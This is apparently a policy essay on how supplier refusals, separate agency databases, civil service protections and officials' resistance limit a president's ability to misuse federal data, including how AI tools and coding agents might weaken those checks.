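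Refusing had some effect. It turned a contract negotiation into a public dispute, prompted Senator Elizabeth Warren to call for Hegseth to testify, and led to a lawsuit that put the government's reasons on the record. If a supplier refused to help with the plan against the donors and said why, it could warn the public before the first audits began. But it can refuse only if it knows about the plan. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" makes the supplier less likely to know, because an agency need not tell it what the agency is doing, and agency staff must follow the president's and attorney general's view of what is lawful.

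A supplier's refusal could have more effect if other suppliers insisted on the same limits. The day before the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would push for the same two limits as Anthropic, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company to do the same, according to Ma. On the evening of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Three days later, Altman said the company would amend the agreement to make clear that its AI would not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans. That wording seems to allow surveillance that officials describe as incidental to something else. OpenAI would also have the same difficulty checking how the military used its models.

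Hegseth had already moved to prevent suppliers from holding out together by ordering the department in January to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. If every supplier accepts that term, the Pentagon could buy from ten companies and none would have a contractual right to object to a lawful use or a clear way to find out about an unlawful one.

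## How long separate records and software resist an order to join them

Technical fragmentation ought to slow a president most when an order requires joining two agencies' records. Engineers must then connect systems that weren't designed to work together, whereas agencies only had to remove a product to drop Claude. Presidents have clearly asked for such links several times, with very different results. The Department of Defense and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have spent 29 years trying to share one health record for each service member. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added Social Security records to its citizenship-checking system within about two months of a presidential order.

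### Health records since 1997

The Gulf War showed that military and veterans' doctors could not easily see each other's records. In November 1997 President Clinton called for a "comprehensive, life-long medical record for each service member," and in August 1998 he directed the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs to build it. *Computer-Based Patient Records* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the first attempt. The departments would keep their own systems and add an interface that let doctors see records from both. They planned to start using it worldwide in October 2000, but by then they had not finished testing it, and the estimated cost had risen within a year from $270 million to $360 million.

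GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2014) reports that the departments narrowed the project in 2002 to sending Defense records one way, to the VA, when people left the military, and finished that in 2004. Until September 2006, they could not exchange data in both directions in a form that software could act on, and even then they could do so only for outpatient prescriptions and drug allergies.

Congress then passed a 2008 law requiring fully interoperable records by September 30, 2009, meaning that each department's system could exchange information with the other's and use it. The departments said they had met the deadline, partly by showing that Defense could scan medical documents and send them to the VA. President Obama had already announced another lifetime record in April 2009, and the departments missed their goal of having it working nationwide by the end of 2012.

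In March 2011 the two secretaries agreed to replace both systems with a single new one by 2017, at an estimated cost of $29 billion through 2029. They abandoned the plan in February 2013. By that June the program had spent about $564 million, some of it to plan software that was never built. Melvin (2013), in *Electronic Health Records*, told Congress that the reversal raised doubts about whether the departments could work together at all.

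The current attempt began in 2017, when the VA decided to buy the commercial system that Defense was already installing. Defense finished its installation in March 2024, according to a GAO director's testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026). The VA started using the system at its first site in October 2020 and stopped adding sites in April 2023, apart from a hospital it runs jointly with Defense. *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the VA's inspector general linked the system to harm to at least 149 patients. One feature had hidden some referrals, follow-up appointments and laboratory orders.

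The VA resumed the rollout in April 2026. It had the system running at 19 sites by late October and aims for 170 by 2031, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026). The VA had committed about $13.84 billion to the program by March 2025. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence puts the lifetime cost at $37.2 billion, while an outside estimate from 2022 put it at $49.8 billion. In August 2026 the VA raised the ceiling on its main contract, with Oracle, from almost $10 billion to nearly $27 billion. It attributed the increase to "unanticipated complexities," according to MeriTalk's *VA Increases EHRM Contract Ceiling to Nearly $27B* (2026).

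### Software, rivalry and management

Some of the delay had technical causes. Hospitals use different words for the same illness and the same word for different illnesses. GAO gives the example of "cold," which can mean that a patient has a virus, feels chilly or has chronic obstructive lung disease. The VA's old system consists of 104 applications, and staff had customized them at all 128 sites, so there could be as many as 13,312 local versions. Even after both departments bought the same Cerner system, now Oracle's, they were not moving their older health data into it, according to Government Executive's *DOD-VA Health Record Modernization Not Hitting Interoperability Targets, Watchdogs Say* (2022).

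GAO gives more space to money and authority. In the first project, no one could make a decision that bound all the partners. Defense was supposed to pay 40% of the cost but never did, and sometimes held back money it had promised. Meanwhile, the main contractor said early tests between VA facilities showed that the technology worked.

The departments had trouble agreeing on the single system that the secretaries chose in 2011, even though they had found that they shared over 97% of their requirements for inpatient care. They put an existing joint office in charge of building it but filled only about 60% of its jobs. The office's director had to ask the VA for money one project at a time. Neither department would give up its own purchasing rules, so the office followed both sets, and one group of 14 projects would have needed more than 1,300 documents. The VA also preferred to improve its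 own software, while Defense preferred to buy a commercial product.

A joint hospital in North Chicago suggests that unified management does not by itself solve the technical problems. The hospital had one line of command and one source of funding, but none of the three computer links it needed was working when it opened in October 2010. Two were working by December, but in mid-2012 staff still could not place pharmacy orders across the two systems. GAO also blamed poor planning, so the case does not isolate the effect of the technical problems, but rivalry between departments can hardly explain all of the delay.

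The VA attributes its recent progress mostly to management changes. According to ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage* (2026), it replaced several decision-making councils with one that reports to the department's leaders, and it now installs one standard version of the software instead of letting hospitals modify it. The VA added 13 hospitals in 2026, after adding six in the previous five years. In Federal News Network's *VA EHR reboot aims for faster deployments after years of delays* (2026), VA Secretary Doug Collins also blamed earlier failures on too much local variation. Both he and Lawrence have an interest in blaming their predecessors, and Harris found that the VA had still not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations. But Defense finished installing the same product in about seven years, which also suggests that the software was not the main obstacle.

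Every president since 1997 has commanded both departments and could have settled the argument over money or put one person in charge. The health records stayed apart partly because nobody with authority over both departments made them settle the details, and a president who cared more about the result might do so. The case shows that separate systems can block what a president has asked for over decades, but it doesn't show that they would stop a president who made joining them a priority.

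### A citizenship check built in weeks

On March 20, 2025, Trump's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) directed agency heads to give officials chosen by him or by them "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and software. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw internal guidance that hindered sharing, and Trump also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. The order set no deadline for connecting any particular systems, and it applied only "to the maximum extent consistent with law." POGO, a watchdog group, objected that the order went against good security practice. Pooled records do give an outside attacker a better target, as supporters of separate systems would expect.

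Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026) traces the best-documented link of that year to a different order, a March 2025 order on elections that told agencies to help states check whether registered voters were citizens. Agencies had for decades used a DHS system called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), the government added people born in the United States to SAVE, connected the system to Social Security records, and let users search for many people at once.

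David Jennings, a senior official at the DHS agency that runs SAVE, said the expanded tool took only two weeks to get running, according to The New Republic's *New DHS Tool to Check Voters’ Citizenship Status Is Already a Mess*. States were checking voters with it by May. By September 2026 the government had used it to check more than 65 million voters from 26 states and had flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

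The speed reduced accuracy. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026) found that DHS had deployed the tool while still adding data to it. SAVE often missed that an immigrant had since become a citizen. The local results in the next table come from ProPublica, Texas Public Radio, Popular Information's *The broken database that could upend the 2026 election* (2026) and The Washington Times (2026).

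| Place | Voters flagged | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 of 18 million | About 20% proved they were citizens and got their registration back |
| Travis County, Texas | Not stated | A quarter had already proved their citizenship |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | A check against passport data cut the list to 133, so at least 81% of the flags were wrong |

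The Texas figure is probably too low. Counties gave people 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed those who did not reply, so a citizen who missed the letter would not count as an error. In Denton County, most of the 84 people SAVE had flagged did not reply. Officials removed them, and suspected that most of them were eligible voters.

Errors like these are hard to avoid when the people a system looks for are rare. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, of whom 1,000 are noncitizens. A system that catches 90% of the noncitizens and wrongly flags only one citizen in 10,000 would flag 900 noncitizens and about 1,000 citizens. It would be right about 99.99% of citizens, and more than half of its flags would still be wrong. (These numbers are illustrative. The plaintiffs who challenged SAVE complained in September that the government had not released an error rate.)

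Differences between databases did harm in both cases, but to different people. When the VA's new system lost laboratory orders, its own doctors and patients complained, and the department stopped. When SAVE misread a citizen's status, the voter had to correct the error. Missouri told counties to block flagged voters temporarily before anyone had confirmed the results. Mismatched records are therefore a much stronger obstacle for a government that needs accurate results than for one that can leave the people it is checking to deal with its mistakes. In the plan against the donors, a faulty match might lead to an audit of the wrong person, and the White House might not care.

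The president's authority also did not extend to the states' voter lists. DHS could connect its own system to Social Security without asking anyone outside the executive branch, but it needed the states to provide the lists. The New Republic reported that 27 states had agreed to use SAVE while others hesitated over errors, privacy and the possible use of the data for deportations. The hesitant states could have uploaded their lists as easily as the others, but the president could not order them to, so they stayed out.

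### What the privacy laws require

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, six years after it helped stop the National Data Center, again out of fear of a central file on everyone. The act generally forbids an agency to disclose a record about a person without that person's written consent. One of its broadest exceptions covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that fits the reason it collected the record. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare their files automatically. The League of Women Voters, which led the lawsuit against SAVE, explains that agencies must disclose such programs to the public and to Congress. These rules mainly cover comparisons used to decide benefits or check federal payrolls, so they might not cover a search of the donors' records for possible crimes.

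An agency partly controls the Privacy Act's main safeguard, because it writes the public notice. DHS published its notice for the modified SAVE in October 2025, about five months after states began using the new version. The software did not enforce the law in the meantime, so enforcement depended on someone suing.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had no statutory authority to overhaul SAVE and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LWV v. DHS Order* (2026) set aside the October notice. By then the expanded system had been running for about 13 months. On September 4, an appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, according to the Department of Homeland Security's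 *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026).

The Supreme Court suspended the lower court's ruling later that month, with three justices dissenting, so the government could use the expanded SAVE again while the case continued. The majority gave the narrow reason that the ruling had prevented the government from helping states look into individual voters' cases. Federal law allows states to do this even within 90 days of a federal election, when they may not remove voters systematically. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens whom the system might misidentify.

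The results affected voters within weeks. In October, Utah mailed ballots listing only federal races to more than 4,000 people who had not answered letters about their citizenship, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began, although its election board later confirmed that all citizens among them could still vote.

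The outcomes of two other cases from 2025 also depended more on law than on software. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency already had access to Social Security records when a federal judge in Maryland blocked them on March 20, the day Trump signed the order on sharing data. The Supreme Court restored their access on June 6 while the lawsuit continued, so the court case kept them out for 78 days. They needed no new link between databases because they were working inside the Social Security Administration's own systems.

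Tax records have stronger protection. Federal law makes them confidential unless a statute specifically allows a disclosure, and an official who reveals them illegally can go to prison. One exception lets the IRS give some information to agencies investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement that relied on this exception to help immigration officers find people. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November, more than three months after the IRS supplied the addresses, a federal judge in Washington found that it had probably broken the confidentiality law and halted further transfers.

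The next table compares how long each link took.

| Link | Order or decision | First use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense health records sent one way to the VA | November 1997 | By 2004 | Disputes over money and authority, poor planning, incompatible data |
| The same record system at Defense and the VA | June 2017 | Incomplete. The VA expects to finish in 2031 | Local customization, patient safety, management |
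| Social Security records added to SAVE | March 2025 | May 2025 | Little before launch. A court ruling stopped it for about three months in 2026 |
| Tax addresses sent to immigration officers | April 2025 | August 2025 | Unclear for the first transfer. A court stopped later ones |

### Why copying is easier than merging

The fast projects did a different kind of work from the slow ones. To check a voter's citizenship, SAVE needs little more than a name, a date of birth, an identifying number and an answer from another agency's records. The Social Security Administration's staff can keep using their own software, and an out-of-date answer does not delay pension payments.

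A merged health record has to do much more than a one-way transfer. A VA doctor may change a prescription that a military doctor wrote, so the system must identify the current version, warn about dangerous drug combinations, and send the order to the right pharmacy. Hospitals have to move years of records and retrain thousands of staff while they keep treating patients. The departments finished the one-way transfer about two years after narrowing the first project to that task, but they are still installing a shared system nine years after the VA chose it.

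The delay also depends on the number of links. If ten agencies had to exchange data directly with one another, engineers would have to build 45 two-way connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If the agencies only had to send copies to one office, they would need ten one-way transfers. The office would still have to match each person's records, but it would not have to make the agencies' systems work together.

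A president who wanted a combined profile of each donor could therefore avoid most of what has delayed the VA. The agencies could export their files on a few thousand people, and one team could match them by Social Security number. The copies would soon be out of date, which would matter to a doctor but not much to someone looking for a reason to investigate. Separate systems are thus a serious technical obstacle to running the whole government on one system, but only a weak obstacle to collecting files on chosen people.

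A copy made for one purpose can also help with the next. In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use SAVE and other federal records to compile a list of adult citizens in each state. Agencies missed the deadline of 60 days before the election, and Texas Public Radio reported that officials were still working on the lists while opponents challenged the order in court. This project seems harder than the first link because agencies must identify every adult citizen living in a state, not just look up the names a state sends.

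### How much AI coding agents could change

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could lower the remaining technical barrier, but the time they save depends on how much of a project is programming. If programming takes up 30% of a project and agents do it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 73% as long as before.

In the health-records case, the VA bought an existing product, so writing code was never most of the work. Of the $13.84 billion the VA had committed by March 2025, $5.85 billion was for the main contract, and the rest was for things like computer equipment, management and the health service's own costs. If AI had halved the cost of the entire contract, the total would have fallen by only about 21%. AI would not have settled who paid for what, or persuaded hospitals to give up their local versions. It might have helped with the 1,300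 purchasing documents, though the departments could have avoided many of those by agreeing on one set of rules.

Faster programming would have helped even less with SAVE. If its engineers needed two weeks, faster work could have saved two weeks at most. Better programming could not have identified every immigrant who had since become a citizen, because the Social Security Administration's files did not always contain that information.

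Agents could make more difference in cases between these extremes, where an agency has old, poorly documented software that few people understand. At the VA, for example, someone has to find out where each hospital's customized applications store an allergy or a canceled order, and an agent could do much of this repetitive work for every site at once. Some agencies, including the Treasury, already use such tools. But a private company's success in translating its old code is only limited evidence that government could do the same. The company may own all the systems involved and be free to drop the features that cause trouble, while a benefits agency has to keep paying everyone correctly under rules it cannot change.

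Language models could weaken the barrier more by reducing the need for integration. At the highest level of sharing GAO describes, software can act on the data directly, for example by warning a doctor about an allergy. At lower levels, one department can see the other's notes, but a person has to search through them, which took so long that this kind of sharing was of limited use for large numbers of people. A language model can read notes, letters and scanned forms as an agency already keeps them, and summarize what they contain about each person on a list. Someone planning to misuse the records might then need only the kind of one-way transfer that the VA and Defense completed in 2004.

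The model would make mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name or treating an accusation as a finding. Those mistakes would make it dangerous to use the results for medical treatment without checking them, but they would do less to deter a president who only wanted leads on political opponents. But the model cannot read files it has no access to, and at most agencies an official still has to approve an account or send a copy of the files.

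## How far officials slow or refuse presidential orders

Before the 1952 election, President Harry Truman liked to predict that if Dwight Eisenhower, a general, won, he would sit at the president's desk and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. The political scientist Richard Neustadt (2012), in *How powerful is the presidency?*, an excerpt from his 1960 book, suggests that Truman was right. An aide told Neustadt in 1958 that Eisenhower still reacted with "shocked surprise" when a decision was not carried out or was carried out wrong. According to BloombergQuint's *The 1960 Book That Explains Why Trump Is a Failure*, the book's lesson was that the presidency is a weak office in itself, although a skilled president can gain great influence.

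Neustadt thought that command alone worked only under unusual conditions. Officials had to be sure that the president personally wanted something done, understand exactly what it was, have the means to do it and accept the president's right to ask. Publicity also helped. One of his examples was Truman's 1952 order to seize the country's steel mills. The commerce secretary took over the mills within hours, but the Supreme Court later overturned the seizure. An order can therefore meet all these conditions and still be unlawful. The order to drop Anthropic also met these conditions, which may be why several agencies complied within three days.

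### Measuring control and capacity

An order can fail even if nobody disobeys it, because an agency may lack the administrative capacity (staff, expertise and management) to carry it out. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) tried to measure how much control and capacity each matter when agencies write regulations.

Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, studied presidential control using a survey of federal executives from the second half of 2020. It went to 16,232 people, and 9% completed it. The 492 respondents who worked on regulations rated how much influence various groups had over their agency's regulatory plans. Those in executive agencies gave the highest ratings to political appointees, the White House and its budget office. About 77% of respondents in executive agencies said their agency's policy agenda had changed moderately or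 significantly after Trump took office in 2017, compared with about 60% in independent commissions. The people who completed the survey may differ from the large majority who did not, but the results suggest that presidents have little trouble deciding what agencies work on.

For capacity, he used more than 115 million personnel records from 1998 to 2021, in which the same employee can appear many times. He picked out occupations that involve making policy, such as attorneys and budget analysts, and combined five figures for each agency:

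- the number of employees in those occupations
- the share of them with a college degree
- their average length of service
- their average salary
- their share of the agency's white-collar staff

A statistical model determined the weight of each figure, producing scores from −2.38 to 3.59 with an average of zero. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission scored fairly high, while the Treasury and Homeland Security scored low. Homeland Security had no central policy office until 2005, and in its early years it sent even the choice of border guards' uniforms to the White House.

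Bednar then followed 5,161 regulations that agencies proposed during the first terms of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump. Agencies finished about 64% of them before the term ended. He estimates that, at any given time, an agency whose capacity was one standard deviation above the average was 57% more likely to finish a pending regulation, while an agency equally far below the average was about 26% less likely. These estimates account for the agency's workload, its legal independence and how far its politics were from the president's.

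He also concludes that presidents struggle in low-capacity agencies even when they have strong control over them. His estimates for all agencies imply that one extra point on a legal independence scale of 0 to about 3 lowers a high-capacity agency's rate of finishing regulations by roughly 26%, but a low-capacity agency's by only about 4%. Tighter control therefore seems to help a president substantially only in agencies whose staff can do the work.

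This evidence is weaker than the evidence that capacity matters. When Bednar left out the independent commissions, the pattern reversed, and the result was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. For executive departments, which run most of the government's declared AI, the study gives good reason to think that low capacity slows a president down, but little reason to think that control stops working.

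The scores also do not measure the enforcement work needed for the plan against the donors. Bednar excluded tax auditors and border patrol officers because they do not write policy, and he warns against using the scores to judge enforcement. The Treasury may be slow to write tax regulations but quick to open audits.

### How stronger control can weaken execution

Bednar's argument amounts to a third position in the dispute between supporters of separate systems and those who emphasize the president's command. He argues that presidential power depends on both control over agencies and the agencies' capacity to act. Control directs that capacity toward the president's goals but does not create it, and efforts to increase control can destroy it.

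Suppose, using made-up figures, that an agency accepts 80% of a president's orders and can carry out 60% of those it accepts. The president gets 48% of what he asks for. If mass dismissals raise acceptance to 95% but drive out so many skilled people that the agency can carry out only 40% of the orders it accepts, he gets 38%, so a president who wanted results would have been better off with the less obedient staff.

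There is some evidence for this trade-off. Independent commissions had an average capacity score of 0.41, compared with −0.07 for executive agencies, and Bednar thinks insulation from politics helps them recruit and keep experts. But he acknowledges that Devins and Lewis reached a conflicting result when they asked executives to rate agencies' skills. If Bednar is right, the commissions that *Trump v. Slaughter* brought under the president's control may gradually become less useful to presidents.

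Experienced officials are also hard to replace. The average federal policymaker has served for 15.6 years. Trump's 2024 campaign talked of replacing 50,000 career employees, equal to about 64% of the government's white-collar hiring in the Washington area from 2015 to 2019. Two years into his first term, he had named candidates for only 74% of the roughly 1,300 posts that need Senate approval.

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) presents a mathematical model of what happens when the White House imposes policies on officials who care about policy. In the model, these officials put in less effort, and some quit rather than take part in something they dislike. Moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with more extreme views may wait for the next president. If real officials behave this way, an agency under heavy pressure could lose the people whose objections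 would have been hardest to dismiss as partisan.

The staff cuts of 2025 quickly affected the government's lawyers. Bednar quotes a Justice Department attorney who told a judge that his branch had lost half its staff while facing about 80 new lawsuits. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as working at cross-purposes by cutting the workforce while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals. The administration is turning to AI to make up the difference.

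A weakened agency may be no safer. Low capacity mostly obstructs work that must be done well, such as writing a regulation that can survive a lawsuit. But an unjustified audit can harm a donor even if the agency later loses in court. The plan to audit the donors might therefore go ahead despite staff cuts that severely hampered much of the president's lawful program.

### What happens to presidential directives

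Researchers know less about how agencies respond to direct presidential orders than about how they handle regulations a president wants. Kennedy (2015) studied whether agencies comply with executive orders.

Acs (2020), in *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy*, models why compliance varies. A directive's success depends on both an appointee, whom the president can dismiss, and a career official, whom the president cannot. The president sees whether the directive succeeded but not how much each contributed. The threat of dismissal can induce compliance, but the president may punish an appointee for a career official's lack of effort. Acs concludes that the formal authority to give orders and dismiss subordinates can produce real authority but does not guarantee it.

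The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how often officials slow or refuse orders. In the model, a president would be in a stronger position with the power to dismiss career officials and with better information about who did what, such as software logs that show which analyst opened a case and which one did not act on it.

Agencies also influence orders before the president signs them. Yeatman, in *Is Presidential Administration Harder for Republican Presidents?*, discusses research by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige on how the White House budget office circulates draft executive orders among agencies, which push for changes. This bargaining takes presidents time and effort. It also makes compliance harder to measure, since agencies may readily follow an order from which they have already removed what they disliked. An order that a president announces on social media may skip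 this stage.

Grants are another example, closer to the donor plan because the decisions favor or disfavor particular groups. In *Implementing presidential particularism*, Napolio (2021) studied whether agencies steer grant money the way a president wants, and he argues that these agencies can either advance or frustrate the president's priorities.

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), the most relevant study for government AI, checked how agencies had carried out two of Trump's first-term executive orders on AI and a 2020 statute. Using public information, it could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half the agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that clearly used machine learning. Some agencies may have done work that they did not publish, so the true implementation rate could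 be higher.

Those rates describe the early 2020s. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022, and by the 2025 inventory 41 agencies were listing individual uses. The lists are still incomplete, as the FBI's missing entries show. The fast response to the Anthropic order doesn't prove that agencies have become more obedient, since dropping a chatbot is much easier than finding every AI system in a department.

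### Why officials fail to comply

Researchers who count unfulfilled presidential orders often cannot tell why each one failed, but the cause determines whether an unlawful order would fail the same way. The table shows how each of four causes would affect the plan against the donors.

| Cause | What might happen | What the president could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agency has too few auditors, or its software cannot search for named people | Hire contractors, borrow staff or use another agency |
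| Ignorance | The order never reaches the right office, or nobody knows which system holds the records | Repeat the order and check on progress |
| Delay | Managers accept the order but ask for meetings, legal reviews and more time | Set deadlines and dismiss managers who miss them |
| Refusal on legal grounds | An official says the audits would be illegal and will not open them | Replace the official or obtain a favorable legal opinion |

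Inability and ignorance obstruct good orders as much as bad ones. They can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a new contract or a better inventory. Inability would probably do little to stop the donor plan, because the agencies already audit taxpayers and review benefits every day.

The plan may even work better if the staff know little, because each audit could look routine to the analyst who opens it. People who know where the list came from are the most likely to refuse, so a president would have good reason to tell the staff as little as possible.

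Delay stops an unlawful order only if something else happens in the meantime. In South Korea, soldiers' hesitation mattered because the legislature needed only a few hours to vote. Donors would need much longer to notice a pattern in their audits, find lawyers and get before a judge. A delay of several months could give them that time, but it would be useless if nobody outside the agency knew about the plan.

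Deliberate delay is also hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness. Sherk (2021), in *Tales from the Swamp*, a report for the America First Policy Institute, accuses career staff at the Labor Department of deliberately stalling a regulation that the department's leaders wanted. He says about a dozen of them claimed to need a year to draft it, and that a competent private lawyer could have done it in two or three weeks. This may have been sabotage, but the average completed regulation in Bednar's data took almost ten months to go from published proposal to final version, not counting the time to write the proposal. Agencies also have to analyze a regulation's effects on the economy and small businesses before they publish it.

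Of the four, only refusal on legal grounds depends on whether the order is lawful. It can also expose the plan, because an official who gives a legal reason creates a record that investigators can later find. But it stops the plan only if the president cannot work around the person who refuses. If one analyst will not open the cases and the next one will, the refusal only delays the plan by a few days and perhaps leaves a witness who can describe it.

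### What protects an official who refuses

Early American law gave officials a strong financial reason to refuse unlawful orders. *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026) explains that an official who exceeded the law was personally liable for the harm, like any private citizen. The Supreme Court held a naval officer liable for carrying out unlawful orders, reasoning that the orders could not make his act legal. Congress often required officials to post a bond so that an injured person could collect. Each official therefore had to take far more personal responsibility for deciding whether an action was lawful.

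Officials could once owe damages personally for honest mistakes, such as enforcing a statute that a court later struck down. During the Civil War, Congress began to protect soldiers and officials who had followed presidential orders, and in 1946 the federal government took over most liability for its employees' wrongs. An official who obeys an unlawful order today is therefore less likely to owe damages personally, while one who refuses may still lose their job.

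Soldiers' duty to obey covers only lawful orders. Military law does not excuse a soldier who follows an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal. But it presumes that orders are lawful unless they are obviously criminal, and a soldier who refuses one usually learns whether it was lawful only when a military judge decides. These rules give fairly clear guidance to a soldier whose commander orders the killing of peaceful protesters, but much less to an intelligence analyst whose commander asks for a search on a list of names, because many such searches are legal.

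Civilian employees have more explicit protection. Federal law forbids agencies to punish most employees for refusing an order that would require them to break a law or, since 2017, a rule or regulation. Whistleblower law separately protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. An employee who reports the donor plan therefore needs only a reasonable belief that it is illegal, but one who refuses to take part may be protected only if it actually is. Reporting is safer for the employee, although it does not by itself stop the work.

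The 1998 law that forbids the president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer also requires any IRS employee who receives such a request to report it to an inspector general. An employee who fails to do so can go to prison. This duty is probably the best protection the donors have at any of the ten agencies, but an analyst who receives the list from a supervisor may not know that it came from the White House.

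An employee who believes a dismissal was unlawful usually has to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employment disputes. Bednar notes that in early 2025 many courts refused to intervene in mass dismissals because employees had not yet used administrative procedures. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the board's members at will too. The employee may eventually win back pay and reinstatement, but by then someone else could have finished the audits.

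### Making career staff easier to dismiss

Trump has tried since his first term to remove these protections from career employees who influence policy. In October 2020 he created a category called Schedule F for jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. President Biden abolished it three months later, before it had much effect, and Trump restored it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The rule that Gorsuch cited in *Slaughter* followed in 2026 and moved many more positions into the exempt group.

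Employees in these positions lose their usual right to appeal a dismissal. They can also lose the legal protection for refusing an unlawful order, because the statute that provides it does not cover jobs the government has exempted because of their policy role. Trump's original order directed agencies to write their own rules against the kinds of retaliation the statute prohibits. An employee might then have to ask the agency that dismissed her to decide whether the dismissal was retaliation.

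The restored order requires employees in the category to carry out the administration's policies as well as they can, "consistent with their constitutional oath," which leaves room to refuse an illegal instruction. But a manager who wanted to punish a refusal could call it poor performance, and without an outside appeal the employee would have little chance to prove otherwise.

Under the change, system administrators and ordinary auditors in the donor plan should keep their protections, because they probably do not make policy. The official who writes the audit software's rules for selecting taxpayers is more likely to fall in the exempt group. If that official changed the rules to favor the names on the list, the auditors might never see an order they could recognize as unlawful.

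A president can also remove potential objectors without accusing anyone of disobedience. By Bednar's count, the administration tried to remove more than 700,000 employees in early 2025 through layoffs, resignation offers and paid leave. An agency that abolishes a whole legal office removes any lawyer there who would have objected, without having to dismiss that lawyer individually.

Some judges would go further than the 2026 rule. Judge James Ho of the federal appeals court in New Orleans has urged courts to consider whether any law that limits the president's power to dismiss executive branch employees is constitutional. *Slaughter* left that question open. If the Supreme Court eventually ruled that no such law is constitutional, Congress could no longer protect the auditor or the system administrator from dismissal either.

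### The objection that resistance is undemocratic

Ho argues that Roberts's point in *Slaughter* about accountability to voters also applies to career staff. He complains that career employees often behave as "a free-standing interest group" that can make demands on its superiors. If staff can quietly block a lawful policy because they dislike it, an election changes less than it should.

Sherk makes the same complaint with examples from Trump's first term. In one, political appointees had to read public court filings to find out what their own agency was doing. A working paper by Adam White on bureaucratic resistance quotes an anonymous official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the decision to leave the Paris climate agreement. The official said that the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, could probably no longer get career staff to carry out his agenda. Presidents are entitled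 to leave agreements of this kind, and if staff withheld their work because of the decision, they were putting their own policy views ahead of the voters' choice.

The frequency of such resistance is disputed. Sherk, who describes cases of it, advocates making dismissal easier, and an anonymous remark to a newspaper does not show that anyone stopped working. Bednar cites research on the Reagan administration in which career staff tended to defer to appointees even when they disagreed. In other interviews he cites, career staff said it was not their job to make policy. Executives in his own survey likewise reported that presidents and their appointees had more influence over regulatory plans than anyone else.

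The objection is strongest against secret delay. Staff who stall secretly make a decision nobody can hold them responsible for, and they can use the same methods against a president who is trying to stop an abuse. An agency whose staff ignored orders they disliked would not be a reliable safeguard, because some of them might like the plan against the donors.

The objection that officials should not resist an elected president is much weaker when an official openly refuses to break the law. Winning an election does not authorize a president to use audits against opponents, and Congress, which voters also elect, has made it a crime for a president even to ask for one. But officials can be wrong about the law, and a president cannot govern if every employee's legal opinion is final. When an official refuses openly, the president's lawyers can at least respond, and a court or Congress can settle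 the matter.

The two kinds of resistance therefore call for different rules. A law could protect employees who send a written legal objection to an inspector general without protecting those who stall. The 2026 rule makes both groups equally easy to dismiss, and those who object openly are much easier to identify.

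## What happens to resistance when AI does the officials' work

Job protections and threats of dismissal can influence officials who think an order may be illegal, but they don't affect software, which has no job to lose. If agencies give the work of analysts, auditors and administrators to AI, fewer people have to agree to the plan against the donors, and fewer can expose it. In the earlier example of a plot with twenty accomplices, giving the work of 17 of them to AI would cut the risk of exposure from 64% to about 14%, even if every agency still had its own system.

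### The president's preferences in every agency

Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. He thinks AI that already exists or will exist within a few years could remove that limit.

Rozenshtein describes a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. The White House would use it throughout the executive branch to check memos and recommendations against the president's priorities. He thinks even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could generate a presidential position on all the others, down to the labeling of organic food. To keep the model accurate, staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and ask for corrections.

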